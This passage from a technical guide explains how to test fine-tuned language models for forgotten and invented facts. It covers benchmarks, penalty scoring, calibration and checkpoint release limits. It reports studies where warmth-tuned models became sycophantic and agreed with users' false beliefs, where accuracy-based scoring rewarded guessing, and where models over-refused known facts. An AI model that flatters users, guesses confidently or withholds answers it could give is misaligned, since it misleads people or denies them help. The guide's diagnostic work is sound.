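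A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions, so some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. The passages may also contain clues, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The smaller models that many developers fine-tune still lack many facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

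The method used by Calderon and colleagues applies directly to fine-tuning, though they did not study its effects. A developer can ask again about a newly forgotten fact, this time supplying the original context, offering multiple-choice answers or letting the model reason first. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest two reasons why reasoning helps even with simple facts. The extra tokens give the model more computation, and related facts that it writes down can prompt the right answer. If none of these methods recovers a fact, the model is more likely to have lost it. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the forgetting they measured may be failed recall.

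### Guessing about things the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on known facts, so their experiment can't establish whether fine-tuning makes a model guess more about unfamiliar people and places, the main subject of Schulman's argument.

The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues best supports the habit explanation. The answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the training data determined whether a model guessed or abstained on new ones. Interference with stored facts can't easily explain this, because the models had little knowledge of the correct answers to lose.

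Research on models' internals suggests how such a habit could form. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found separate signals in Google's Gemma 2 for names the model recognizes and names it doesn't. They found the signals in the base model, but the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat model refuse questions about people it recognized, while strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about people when it would otherwise have refused to answer.

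Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but recognizing a familiar name suppresses this default. It answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the signal for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

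If refusals depend on signals like these, fine-tuning could make a model guess more without changing any stored fact. Each confident training answer about an unfamiliar name would tend to weaken the connection between unfamiliar names and refusals. Neither study tested this by fine-tuning on unknown facts. Even without such training, a model can guess wrongly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact a user wants. A test that uses only invented names will miss those errors.

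A model can also become less accurate when its training data contains no new facts. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in existing conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models made more errors than the originals on factual and medical questions, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Training on a cold style did not have the same effect.

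The training added no new facts, so new facts can't have caused these errors. The benchmark scores also suggest that the models kept their old knowledge. But a tendency to agree with the user is different from a habit of answering every question, and developers need different test questions to detect it.

### A short diagnostic

The checks below compare the fine-tuned model with the original and with a control model, which the developer trains in the same way but only on known facts. The original should sometimes abstain from answering. Base models rarely abstain without prompting, so a new habit of answering would be hard to see in them.

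| Questions | Result after fine-tuning | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out known facts | Accuracy falls, but not in the control model | Learning the new facts damaged old ones |
| The same facts, grouped by how closely their names and wording resemble the unknown training examples | The most similar group falls furthest | Interference |
| Newly wrong facts, asked again as multiple choice, with context or with reasoning | Many correct answers | Failed recall of facts the model still has |
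| Invented names, and obscure facts about famous names | Fewer abstentions than the control model | A habit of answering |
| Any question the model gets wrong | The answer repeats a distinctive detail from a training example | Leakage from that example |
| Known facts, asked neutrally and by a user who states a false belief | Errors mostly in the second version | Agreement with the user |

Suppose a developer tests 500 held-out facts that the original model knew. The control model gets 10 wrong and the fine-tuned model gets 60 wrong, so the new facts account for about 50 of the errors. The developer then repeats the 60 missed questions as multiple choice with four options each, and the fine-tuned model gets 45 right. Some of those will be lucky guesses. If the model recognizes $r$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then $r + (60 - r)/4 = 45$, which gives $r = 40$, so it can still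 recognize about two-thirds of the facts it seemed to have lost.

The developer also asks about 200 invented people. The original model abstains on 120, the control model on 110 and the fine-tuned model on 30. The fine-tuned model therefore makes up answers about 90 more people than the original. Restoring its access to old facts could correct many of the 60 errors but none of the 90 new guesses.

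## Building a test that shows invented facts

A developer usually saves several checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and has to choose between them. To compare them, the developer runs the same test on each one, and also on the model from before this fine-tuning to separate new errors from old ones.

The table lists five groups of questions for such a test, with examples for a study-abroad adviser like Hosen's. The University of Norvale is fictional.

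| Questions | Example | Failure they reveal | Why the other groups miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out known facts | Which country is the University of Bologna in? | Forgetting | The earlier model may not have known their answers |
| Facts from the training data, in new wording | A short question about a deadline that the dataset mentions in a long conversation | Memorized text that the model can't use to answer a question | They contain no training facts |
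| Real but obscure facts | Who was rector of Bologna in 1932? | Guessing about a name the model recognizes | A model may abstain on strange names and still guess about familiar ones |
| Nonexistent things and false premises | What are the fees at the University of Norvale? Why did Harvard close its medical school? | Answering when there is no answer | Their questions have right answers |
| Requests for long answers | Write a page about the University of Bologna | False details that nobody asked for | A short answer ends before they appear |

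The second group needs an answer key from outside the dataset, because inherited errors, such as the Medicare claim from Hosen's adviser, would count as correct under a key copied from the training answers.

Most instruction datasets don't list the facts they contain. For a run on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Kaplan and colleagues had an AI model flag the examples with factual content. They turned these into short questions, sorted the questions with SLiCK and reserved a set for testing.

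### Short questions with one right answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. For example, a writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. A second person answered each question without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed.

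An AI grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. The questions and reference answers are a bigger source of error. A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the mismatches revealed 28 faulty questions or answers, so about 3% of the benchmark is probably wrong. One question asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years. Such faults lower every checkpoint's score by a similar amount, so they affect comparisons between checkpoints less than absolute scores.

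SimpleQA suits the group of obscure facts. It includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and the small model GPT-4o-mini answered just 8.6% correctly. A developer can't use it to measure forgetting in a small model, which answers very few of these questions correctly even before fine-tuning.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source page or were nearly the same, including most of the 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also dropped questions on which reliable sources conflicted, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader marked a model's answer of 8,333 wrong, but the new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes it.

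To find the grader's weaknesses, they had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature and read the responses whose grades varied most. Extra information, approximate numbers and hedged answers caused most of the inconsistency. Under the revised instructions, a response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't raise its score by listing guesses.

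FACTS Parametric, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), is another source of obscure questions. Its 2,104 questions are built from topics that many users ask about. Wikipedia contains the answer to each one, so the answers were probably in most models' training data. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to come from a failure to learn or recall the fact than from the fact being missing from that data.

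### Things that do not exist

Testing for guesses is easier when the model can't possibly know the answer. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnknownBench, which has three sets of unanswerable questions, each with a control set of similar questions that have answers.

| Set | Unanswerable | Answerable |
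|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent concepts (NEC) | What is the capital city of Eprurg? | What is the capital city of France? |
| False premises (FalseQA) | Name a reason why human blood is colorless? | Name a reason why human blood is red? |
| Altered real questions (RefuNQ) | What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft? | What is the orange stuff on my sushi? |

The control questions show whether a model is abstaining selectively or just abstaining more. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench to compare a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers with one fine-tuned on answers rewritten to keep only what the base model knew. The model trained on rewritten answers declined 66% of the questions about nonexistent concepts, compared with 44% for the other model. But the reported figures imply that it also declined about 27% of the matching questions about real things, compared with 12% for the other model.

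Base models make a poor baseline for this group. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model declined 7.4% of UnknownBench's unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The chat version declined 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones. A developer who starts from a base model should use a control model trained only on known facts as the baseline.

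HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, creates new names for each test. One part mixes words from the names of real species or medicines, producing names such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checks them against databases. In another part, language models generate fictional businesses, events and products, and a web search confirms that they don't exist. Models often recognize names they generated, so two models generate names and a third combines them.

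GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products. Because results vary this much with the kind of name, a developer whose model will answer questions about medicines should test it on invented medicines. This test also needs control questions about real things, because a model can accept few invented names simply by declining most questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the nonexistent things on average, but it also declined 83% of HalluLens's questions about real facts from Wikipedia.

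UnknownBench detects refusals by searching for keywords that signal abstention, apology or denial. This takes little compute, but it can miss good responses to false premises, such as "Human blood is red", that contain none of the keywords. HalluLens instead uses an AI judge to decide whether the response treats the thing asked about as real. The judge's decisions matched people's in about 95% of cases.

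### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single mark for the whole answer loses most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score each piece of information separately. An AI model splits the answer into short claims, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and another model judges whether the passages support each claim. The score for an answer $y$ is

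$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of claims, $C$ is the source and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the first step because many sentences contain nothing to verify. It extracts only claims about events or states in the world, keeps details such as dates attached to them, and replaces pronouns with names. It then searches Google for each claim. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it.

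Suppose a model writes this paragraph about a fictional chemist: "Ilse Brandt was a Danish chemist born in Aarhus in 1911. She studied at the University of Copenhagen and later won the Holm Medal. Her work was a lighthouse for younger chemists." The best available source confirms her nationality, profession, birthplace and university, but gives her birth year as 1913 and doesn't mention a medal.

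| FActScore claims | Supported? | VeriScore claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Danish; she was a chemist | yes; yes | Ilse Brandt was a Danish chemist | yes |
| She was born in Aarhus; she was born in 1911 | yes; no | Ilse Brandt was born in Aarhus in 1911 | no |
| She studied at the University of Copenhagen | yes | Ilse Brandt studied at the University of Copenhagen | yes |
| She won the Holm Medal | no | Ilse Brandt won the Holm Medal | no |
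| Her work was a lighthouse for younger chemists | no | (none) | |

FActScore gives the paragraph 4 out of 7, or 57%. Under VeriScore, 2 of the 4 claims have support, so the precision $P$ is 50%. VeriScore also penalizes short answers through a recall term, $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number expected of a full answer. The final score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

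With $K = 5$, recall is 40% and the score is 44%, while $K = 3$ gives a score of 57%. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in all models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims. A developer should fix $K$ before testing the first checkpoint, or the scores will depend on which models are compared.

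An unsupported claim can still be true. Ilse Brandt's medal, for example, could be real but missing from the source. In a study by Song and colleagues, annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found support for 55%, a contradiction for 2.8%, and inconclusive evidence for the other 42% or so. To estimate how many facts a model invents, someone has to check a sample of the unsupported claims by hand.

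Questions that call for long answers reveal errors that short questions can't. Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by three commercial systems, and in all three, claims near the end were less accurate than those near the beginning. Biographies tend to open with widely repeated facts such as nationality, and an early mistake can lead to others.

The choice of subjects also matters. Min and colleagues used people with Wikipedia pages. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 8,000 names from real conversations with chatbots, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. The benchmark has a model write a paragraph about each name and checks it against web pages collected in advance. Models made more errors about subjects without Wikipedia pages.

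The evidence supported 77% of the claims that Becker and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned model made about 500 WildHalu names, but only 36% of the claims it made in 500 biographies. Obscure people are hard to write about accurately, but some of the gap may come from the evidence, which was a set of Google results for WildHalu and one Wikipedia page for each biography. Both tests ask about one named thing at a time. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one kind of writing doesn't necessarily predict its score on another, so a new test should include requests like those the model's users make.

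For frequent runs, a developer can use *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, or *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore. Open models also let the developer keep the same judge for the whole project, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model.

### Answers from a supplied document

If users will give the model documents, it needs a separate test of whether its answers stay within them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, FACTS Grounding, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. AI judges first reject answers that don't address the request, since a vague answer could otherwise pass by stating almost nothing. They then check the remaining answers against the document and fail any that contain even one ungrounded claim. The score averages the verdicts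 of three judge models from different companies, because models tend to favor their own output.

Tests of memory can't replace a grounding test. In Cheng and colleagues' results with updated judges, Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 76.4% against 63.2% on FACTS Parametric. But it stayed within the document less often, scoring 69.0% against 74.2% on grounding.

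### Choices that change the score

Temperature determines how much a test reveals about weakened knowledge. At temperature $T$, a program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer 40%, and each answer is one token long. If the program always picks the most probable answer, the model is right every time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 69% of the time, and at 1, 60% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the 60% to 52%, the score at temperature 1 falls by eight points, but the score from always picking the most probable answer stays at 100%.

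Asking each question several times also exposes errors that a single sample would usually miss. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will usually pass if the developer asks once, but it has only a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten. Repeated samples also help separate guesses from learned errors. When Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times, the most frequent answers were also more likely to be right. A wrong answer that appears 95 times in 100 was probably learned, while 40 different wrong answers suggest guessing.

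Prompt format can create a false difference in the rate of invented facts between the base model and a tuned checkpoint. A base model needs a few solved examples in its prompt to produce short answers, and a tuned model may not. The safest comparison is to give both models the same solved examples, then run the tuned model again in the format that users will see. Both models should also have the same length limit, since claims later in an answer tend to be wrong more often.

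A grader can pass an ungrounded answer or fail a grounded one, and overall accuracy can hide one of these errors. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each grader on 402 answers that people had labeled. With one prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 84% of the time but passed 98% of the ungrounded answers, which was possible because most of the answers were grounded. With another prompt, it passed 32% of the ungrounded answers but failed 17% of the grounded ones.

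If a grader fails a share $a$ of right answers and passes a share $b$ of wrong ones, the true error rate $e$ follows from the reported rate $q$:

$$e = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose $a$ is 4% and $b$ is 10%. True error rates of 7% and 10% on two checkpoints would appear as 10.0% and 12.6%. This correction works only if the grader has the same error rates on both checkpoints, which may not hold because fine-tuning often changes a model's style. If the tuned model writes longer answers and the grader marks 7% of the right ones wrong instead of 4%, the reported error rate rises by 2.8 points with no change in accuracy. The developer should hand-check a sample from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer.

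Test questions can also leak into the training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test facts appear in the fine-tuning set and the model gets all of them right. Accuracy on the other 700 could fall from 93% to 90%, and overall accuracy would still be 93%. Searching the training data for the names in the test finds the obvious cases. To find reworded questions, a developer can use the method Haas and colleagues used to remove near-duplicates. They converted questions into vectors with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.77. The right cutoff will differ for other embedding models.

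Test questions that leaked into pre-training data are harder to detect because few developers can search that data. HalluLens reduces the risk by generating new questions, and scores on its 5,000 short questions about real facts varied by only about one point between versions. The FACTS benchmarks keep about half of their questions private.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose the model answers 93% of 1,000 held-out known facts correctly at one checkpoint and 90% at a later one. If each checkpoint had received its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of chance variation, would be

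$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1000} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000}} = 0.0125$$

The 3-point fall is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 2 of 100 comparisons. With 250 questions per checkpoint, the same fall would be only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Asking both checkpoints the same questions gives a more sensitive test, because some questions are harder than others and this no longer adds noise. Only the questions whose result changed matter. Suppose the model gets 890 questions right both times and 60 wrong both times, loses 40 and gains 10. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, divides the difference between losses and gains by the square root of their sum:

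$$z = \frac{40 - 10}{\sqrt{40 + 10}} = 4.2$$

The same 3-point fall is now 4.2 standard errors. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, the fall would have come from about 93 losses and 63 gains, and $z$ would again be 2.4. The developer also gets a list of the 40 lost facts, which is more useful than the percentage.

Claims in the same answer aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several others. Suppose a test has 500 answers with 25 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. The 12,500 claims carry about as much information as $12{,}500/(1 + 24 \times 0.2)$, or roughly 2,200, independent claims. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing scores for whole answers about the same subject, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired differences.

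Repeated testing produces false alarms. Five groups of questions and eight checkpoints make 40 comparisons with the baseline, and about two of them will show a difference of more than two standard errors by chance. A fall that continues at the next checkpoint is more convincing than a single low score.

### Adding facts to the loss dashboard

The full test may take hours, but the loss on fact tokens alone is quick enough to compute every hundred updates because the model doesn't have to generate any text. This loss is averaged over the names, dates and numbers in a set of reference answers. The best references are short answers to the held-out known questions, because earlier sentences in a long answer can reveal the fact.

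The other figure compares a true statement with a false variant, as the FACTOR benchmark does. For each known fact, the developer records

$$M = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid x) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives the right city a probability of 60% and a wrong one 2%, so $M$ is 3.4. After some fine-tuning, the probabilities are 30% and 15%, and $M$ is 0.7. The right city is still more probable, but by a much smaller margin. A falling $M$ can therefore be an early sign of forgetting, before any answer changes. The false variant has to be plausible, because an implausible one will keep $M$ high even if the model is forgetting the right answer. Wrong answers that the earlier model sometimes gave to the same question are a good choice, since they are the most likely to overtake the right one.

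## Scoring the answers and deciding whether to release the model

After the test, every short answer from every checkpoint has a grade of right, wrong or abstained. The developer has to use the counts of each grade to decide whether to release the model. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, which scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero.

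### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. An abstention always scores 0. Some other response must be correct, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero of being correct and therefore an expected score above zero. For a birthday the model never learned, a random date scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

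The choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. Scoring by accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Choosing a checkpoint by its scores on standard benchmarks usually has the same bias. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing invented facts could score 5 or 6.

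### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

if it answers. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the developer therefore sets

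$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$. With that penalty, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above two-thirds.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. One way to choose $t$ is to estimate how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one. If the developer of a study-abroad adviser thinks nine correct answers about visa rules would make up for one wrong one, $L$ is 9 and $t$ is 0.9 for questions about visas. A lower threshold may be enough for questions about campus life.

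The example below uses made-up results for two checkpoints on the same 1,000 questions. Checkpoint A has the lower validation loss, which can easily happen when every reference answer states a fact and guessing lowers the loss.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 520 | 470 | 0 |
| Wrong | 460 | 180 | 0 |
| Abstained | 20 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 52% | 47% | 0% |
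| Score at $t = 0.5$ | 60 | 290 | 0 |
| Score at $t = 0.75$ | −860 | −70 | 0 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores higher at $t = 0.5$. At $t = 0.75$, both score lower than a model that never answers. A attempts 330 more questions than B and gives 50 more right answers and 280 more wrong ones, so only about 15% of the extra answers are right. A is therefore the better choice only for a developer whose threshold is below about 15%.

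A model's total score is above zero only if the share of its attempted answers that are right exceeds $t$. That share is 53% for A and 72% for B, so B falls just short when $t = 0.75$. Some of B's answers may still be worth giving, because some are probably much more reliable than others.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can adjust to the penalty. They tested the idea on four leading models of 2025, using the full SimpleQA set and a simple filter against invented facts. The filter has the model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, the filter returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know".

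Each cell below shows the average score per question without the filter and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
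| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The filter lowers every model's score in the first column, ordinary accuracy, so a company that advertises accuracy would have a reason to leave the filter out. The filter improves every model's scores in the other three columns.

With a penalty of 1, the filter helps even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so changing the scoring would be enough to justify using the filter. Stating the rule in the prompt has the separate benefit of changing when the models abstain. Grok 4's unfiltered score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the rule. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it that wrong answers carried no penalty.

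Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so for the "No penalty, rule stated" column, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small accuracy gains in that column therefore come from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unfiltered models scored below zero even though the prompt stated the penalty. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

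Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and a small fine-tuned model may not follow one. A developer should therefore run the test with the prompt users will see and apply the penalty for wrong answers when scoring. A second run with the threshold stated in the prompt then measures whether the model can adjust to it.

The filter could also give checkpoint B a positive score. Suppose two sampled answers agree on 400 of the 650 questions it attempts, and 350 of those 400 answers are right. Abstaining on the other 250 lowers accuracy from 47% to 35% but raises the score at $t = 0.75$ from −70 to 200.

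### Two error rates from the same answers

Reports of a model's "hallucination rate" often leave out what the wrong answers are a share of. For the two checkpoints, the choice matters a great deal:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 46% | 18% |
| Questions the model attempted | 47% | 28% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 96% | 34% |

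The rate among attempts estimates how often a user who gets an answer gets a false one. The rate among questions not answered correctly measures how often the model answers anyway when it lacks the right answer. A knowledgeable model can do well on the first and badly on the second. If a model gives 900 right answers and 90 wrong ones and abstains 10 times, it is wrong in about 9% of its attempts, but the second rate is 90%.

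Results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, show the same split in leading models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each right answer, ignores abstentions and subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for $t = 0.5$.

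According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores aren't comparable with those on the original set. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

At the start of November 2026, a different model led each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These standings predate models released later that month, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

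| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

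A change in the hallucination rate can also look larger than the change in the answers. On the original set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level.

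### Models that look factual because they refuse

Penalizing wrong answers creates the opposite risk. A model that declines everything has no errors, and some scoring methods would give it full marks.

Becker and colleagues report FActScore, the share of supported claims in an answer, and count every refusal as fully supported. The table compares 500 biographies from each of the two models they tested on UnknownBench. One model was fine-tuned on ordinary answers and the other on rewritten ones.

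| | Ordinary answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported share of claims, refusals excluded | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 points to the second model's score. If refusals counted as zero instead, the model trained on ordinary answers would score higher, 33.3 to 26.0. Neither convention is right for every use, and Becker and colleagues warn against taking the higher FActScore to mean better writing at equal coverage.

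The rewritten answers still brought an improvement. Going by the reported percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. The second model made about 2,500 fewer supported claims and 7,000 fewer unsupported ones, so roughly 26% of the claims it dropped had support. By the same reasoning as for checkpoints A and B, that trade is worthwhile at any threshold above about 26%. The refusals were also mostly appropriate, since nearly all of them concerned subjects about which the other model had made things up. However, on WildHalu, the set of names from real chatbot conversations, the model refused some questions about well-known things.

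A developer should therefore report coverage, the share of questions the model attempts, next to every error rate. Coverage is 98% for checkpoint A and 65% for B. The developer should also report coverage separately for held-out known facts, because a model that refuses those questions is withholding answers the earlier model could give.

To check whether a model abstains on many questions it could answer correctly, the developer can tell it to guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, its abstentions fell from 63.2% of SimpleQA questions to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The model answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, so about nine in ten of its abstentions had avoided a wrong answer. If half of the extra answers had been right, the model would have been abstaining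 far too often.

### Calibration error

The penalty rule assumes that a model can tell a 60% guess from a 90% one. Calibration error measures how closely its stated confidence matches its results. The developer asks for a confidence with each answer, sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

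where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose checkpoint B states 90% confidence on the 400 answers that passed the filter and 60% on the other 250. It got 350 of the 400 right, or 87.5%, and 120 of the 250, or 48%. The gaps are 2.5 and 12 points, and the weighted average is about 6 points.

A model can have a low calibration error and still invent many facts, as with the guessed birthdays. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right.

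Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If B gave every answer a confidence of 72%, its calibration error would be almost zero, but a developer could not use that to separate the 400 reliable answers from the rest. The penalized score after filtering by confidence is a better test because it measures whether the confidence helps decide which answers to give.

### A release rule

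A single score can hide a loss in one area if there is a gain in another. For example, a checkpoint could forget known facts without lowering its score if it also abstains on obscure ones. The developer should therefore set a separate release limit for each failure before seeing any results. The limits below are examples for a study-abroad adviser with $t = 0.75$.

| Failure | Measure | Example limit |
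|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Held-out known facts that the new model gets wrong | At most 3% |
| Excessive refusal | Held-out known facts on which it abstains | At most 3% |
| Training facts it can't use | Errors on reworded questions about facts in the training data | At most 10% |
| Guessing | Wrong answers among attempts on real but obscure facts | At most 25% |
| Accepting nonexistent things | Invented names and false premises it accepts as real | At most 5% |
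| False details in long answers | Claims that a person checks and finds false | At most 5% |
| Straying from a document | Answers with at least one ungrounded claim | At most 5% |
| Inherited errors | Wrong answers that repeat a false training example | None about visas, health cover or deadlines |

The 25% limit for guessing follows from the threshold, since answering gains points on average only if more than 75% of attempts are right. The other limits are judgments about harm. An adviser that never receives documents doesn't need the limit on ungrounded claims.

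A checkpoint should pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is within the limit. A checkpoint that accepts 6 of 200 invented names has a rate of 3%, but it fails because the interval extends to 6.4%. One that accepts 30 of 1,000 has the same rate but passes because the interval extends only to 4.3%. Small tests therefore make release harder, which gives the developer a reason to write more questions.

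If the 1,000 questions in the earlier example were all about obscure facts, both checkpoints would fail the limit on guessing, A with 47% of its attempts wrong and B with 28%. With the agreement filter, B's rate would drop to 12.5%, which is within the limit. The developer would then have to repeat the whole test with the filter on, because the filter could push refusals of known facts above 3%.

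If several versions pass every limit, the developer releases the one with the highest penalized score on questions like those users ask. If none passes, the developer keeps the earlier model in service, even if a new version has a much lower loss.

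## Changing the data and the supervised training

If no version passes, the developer has to change something and train again. The right change depends mainly on whether the model needs the facts in the dataset or only a skill, such as answering in a certain format or tone.

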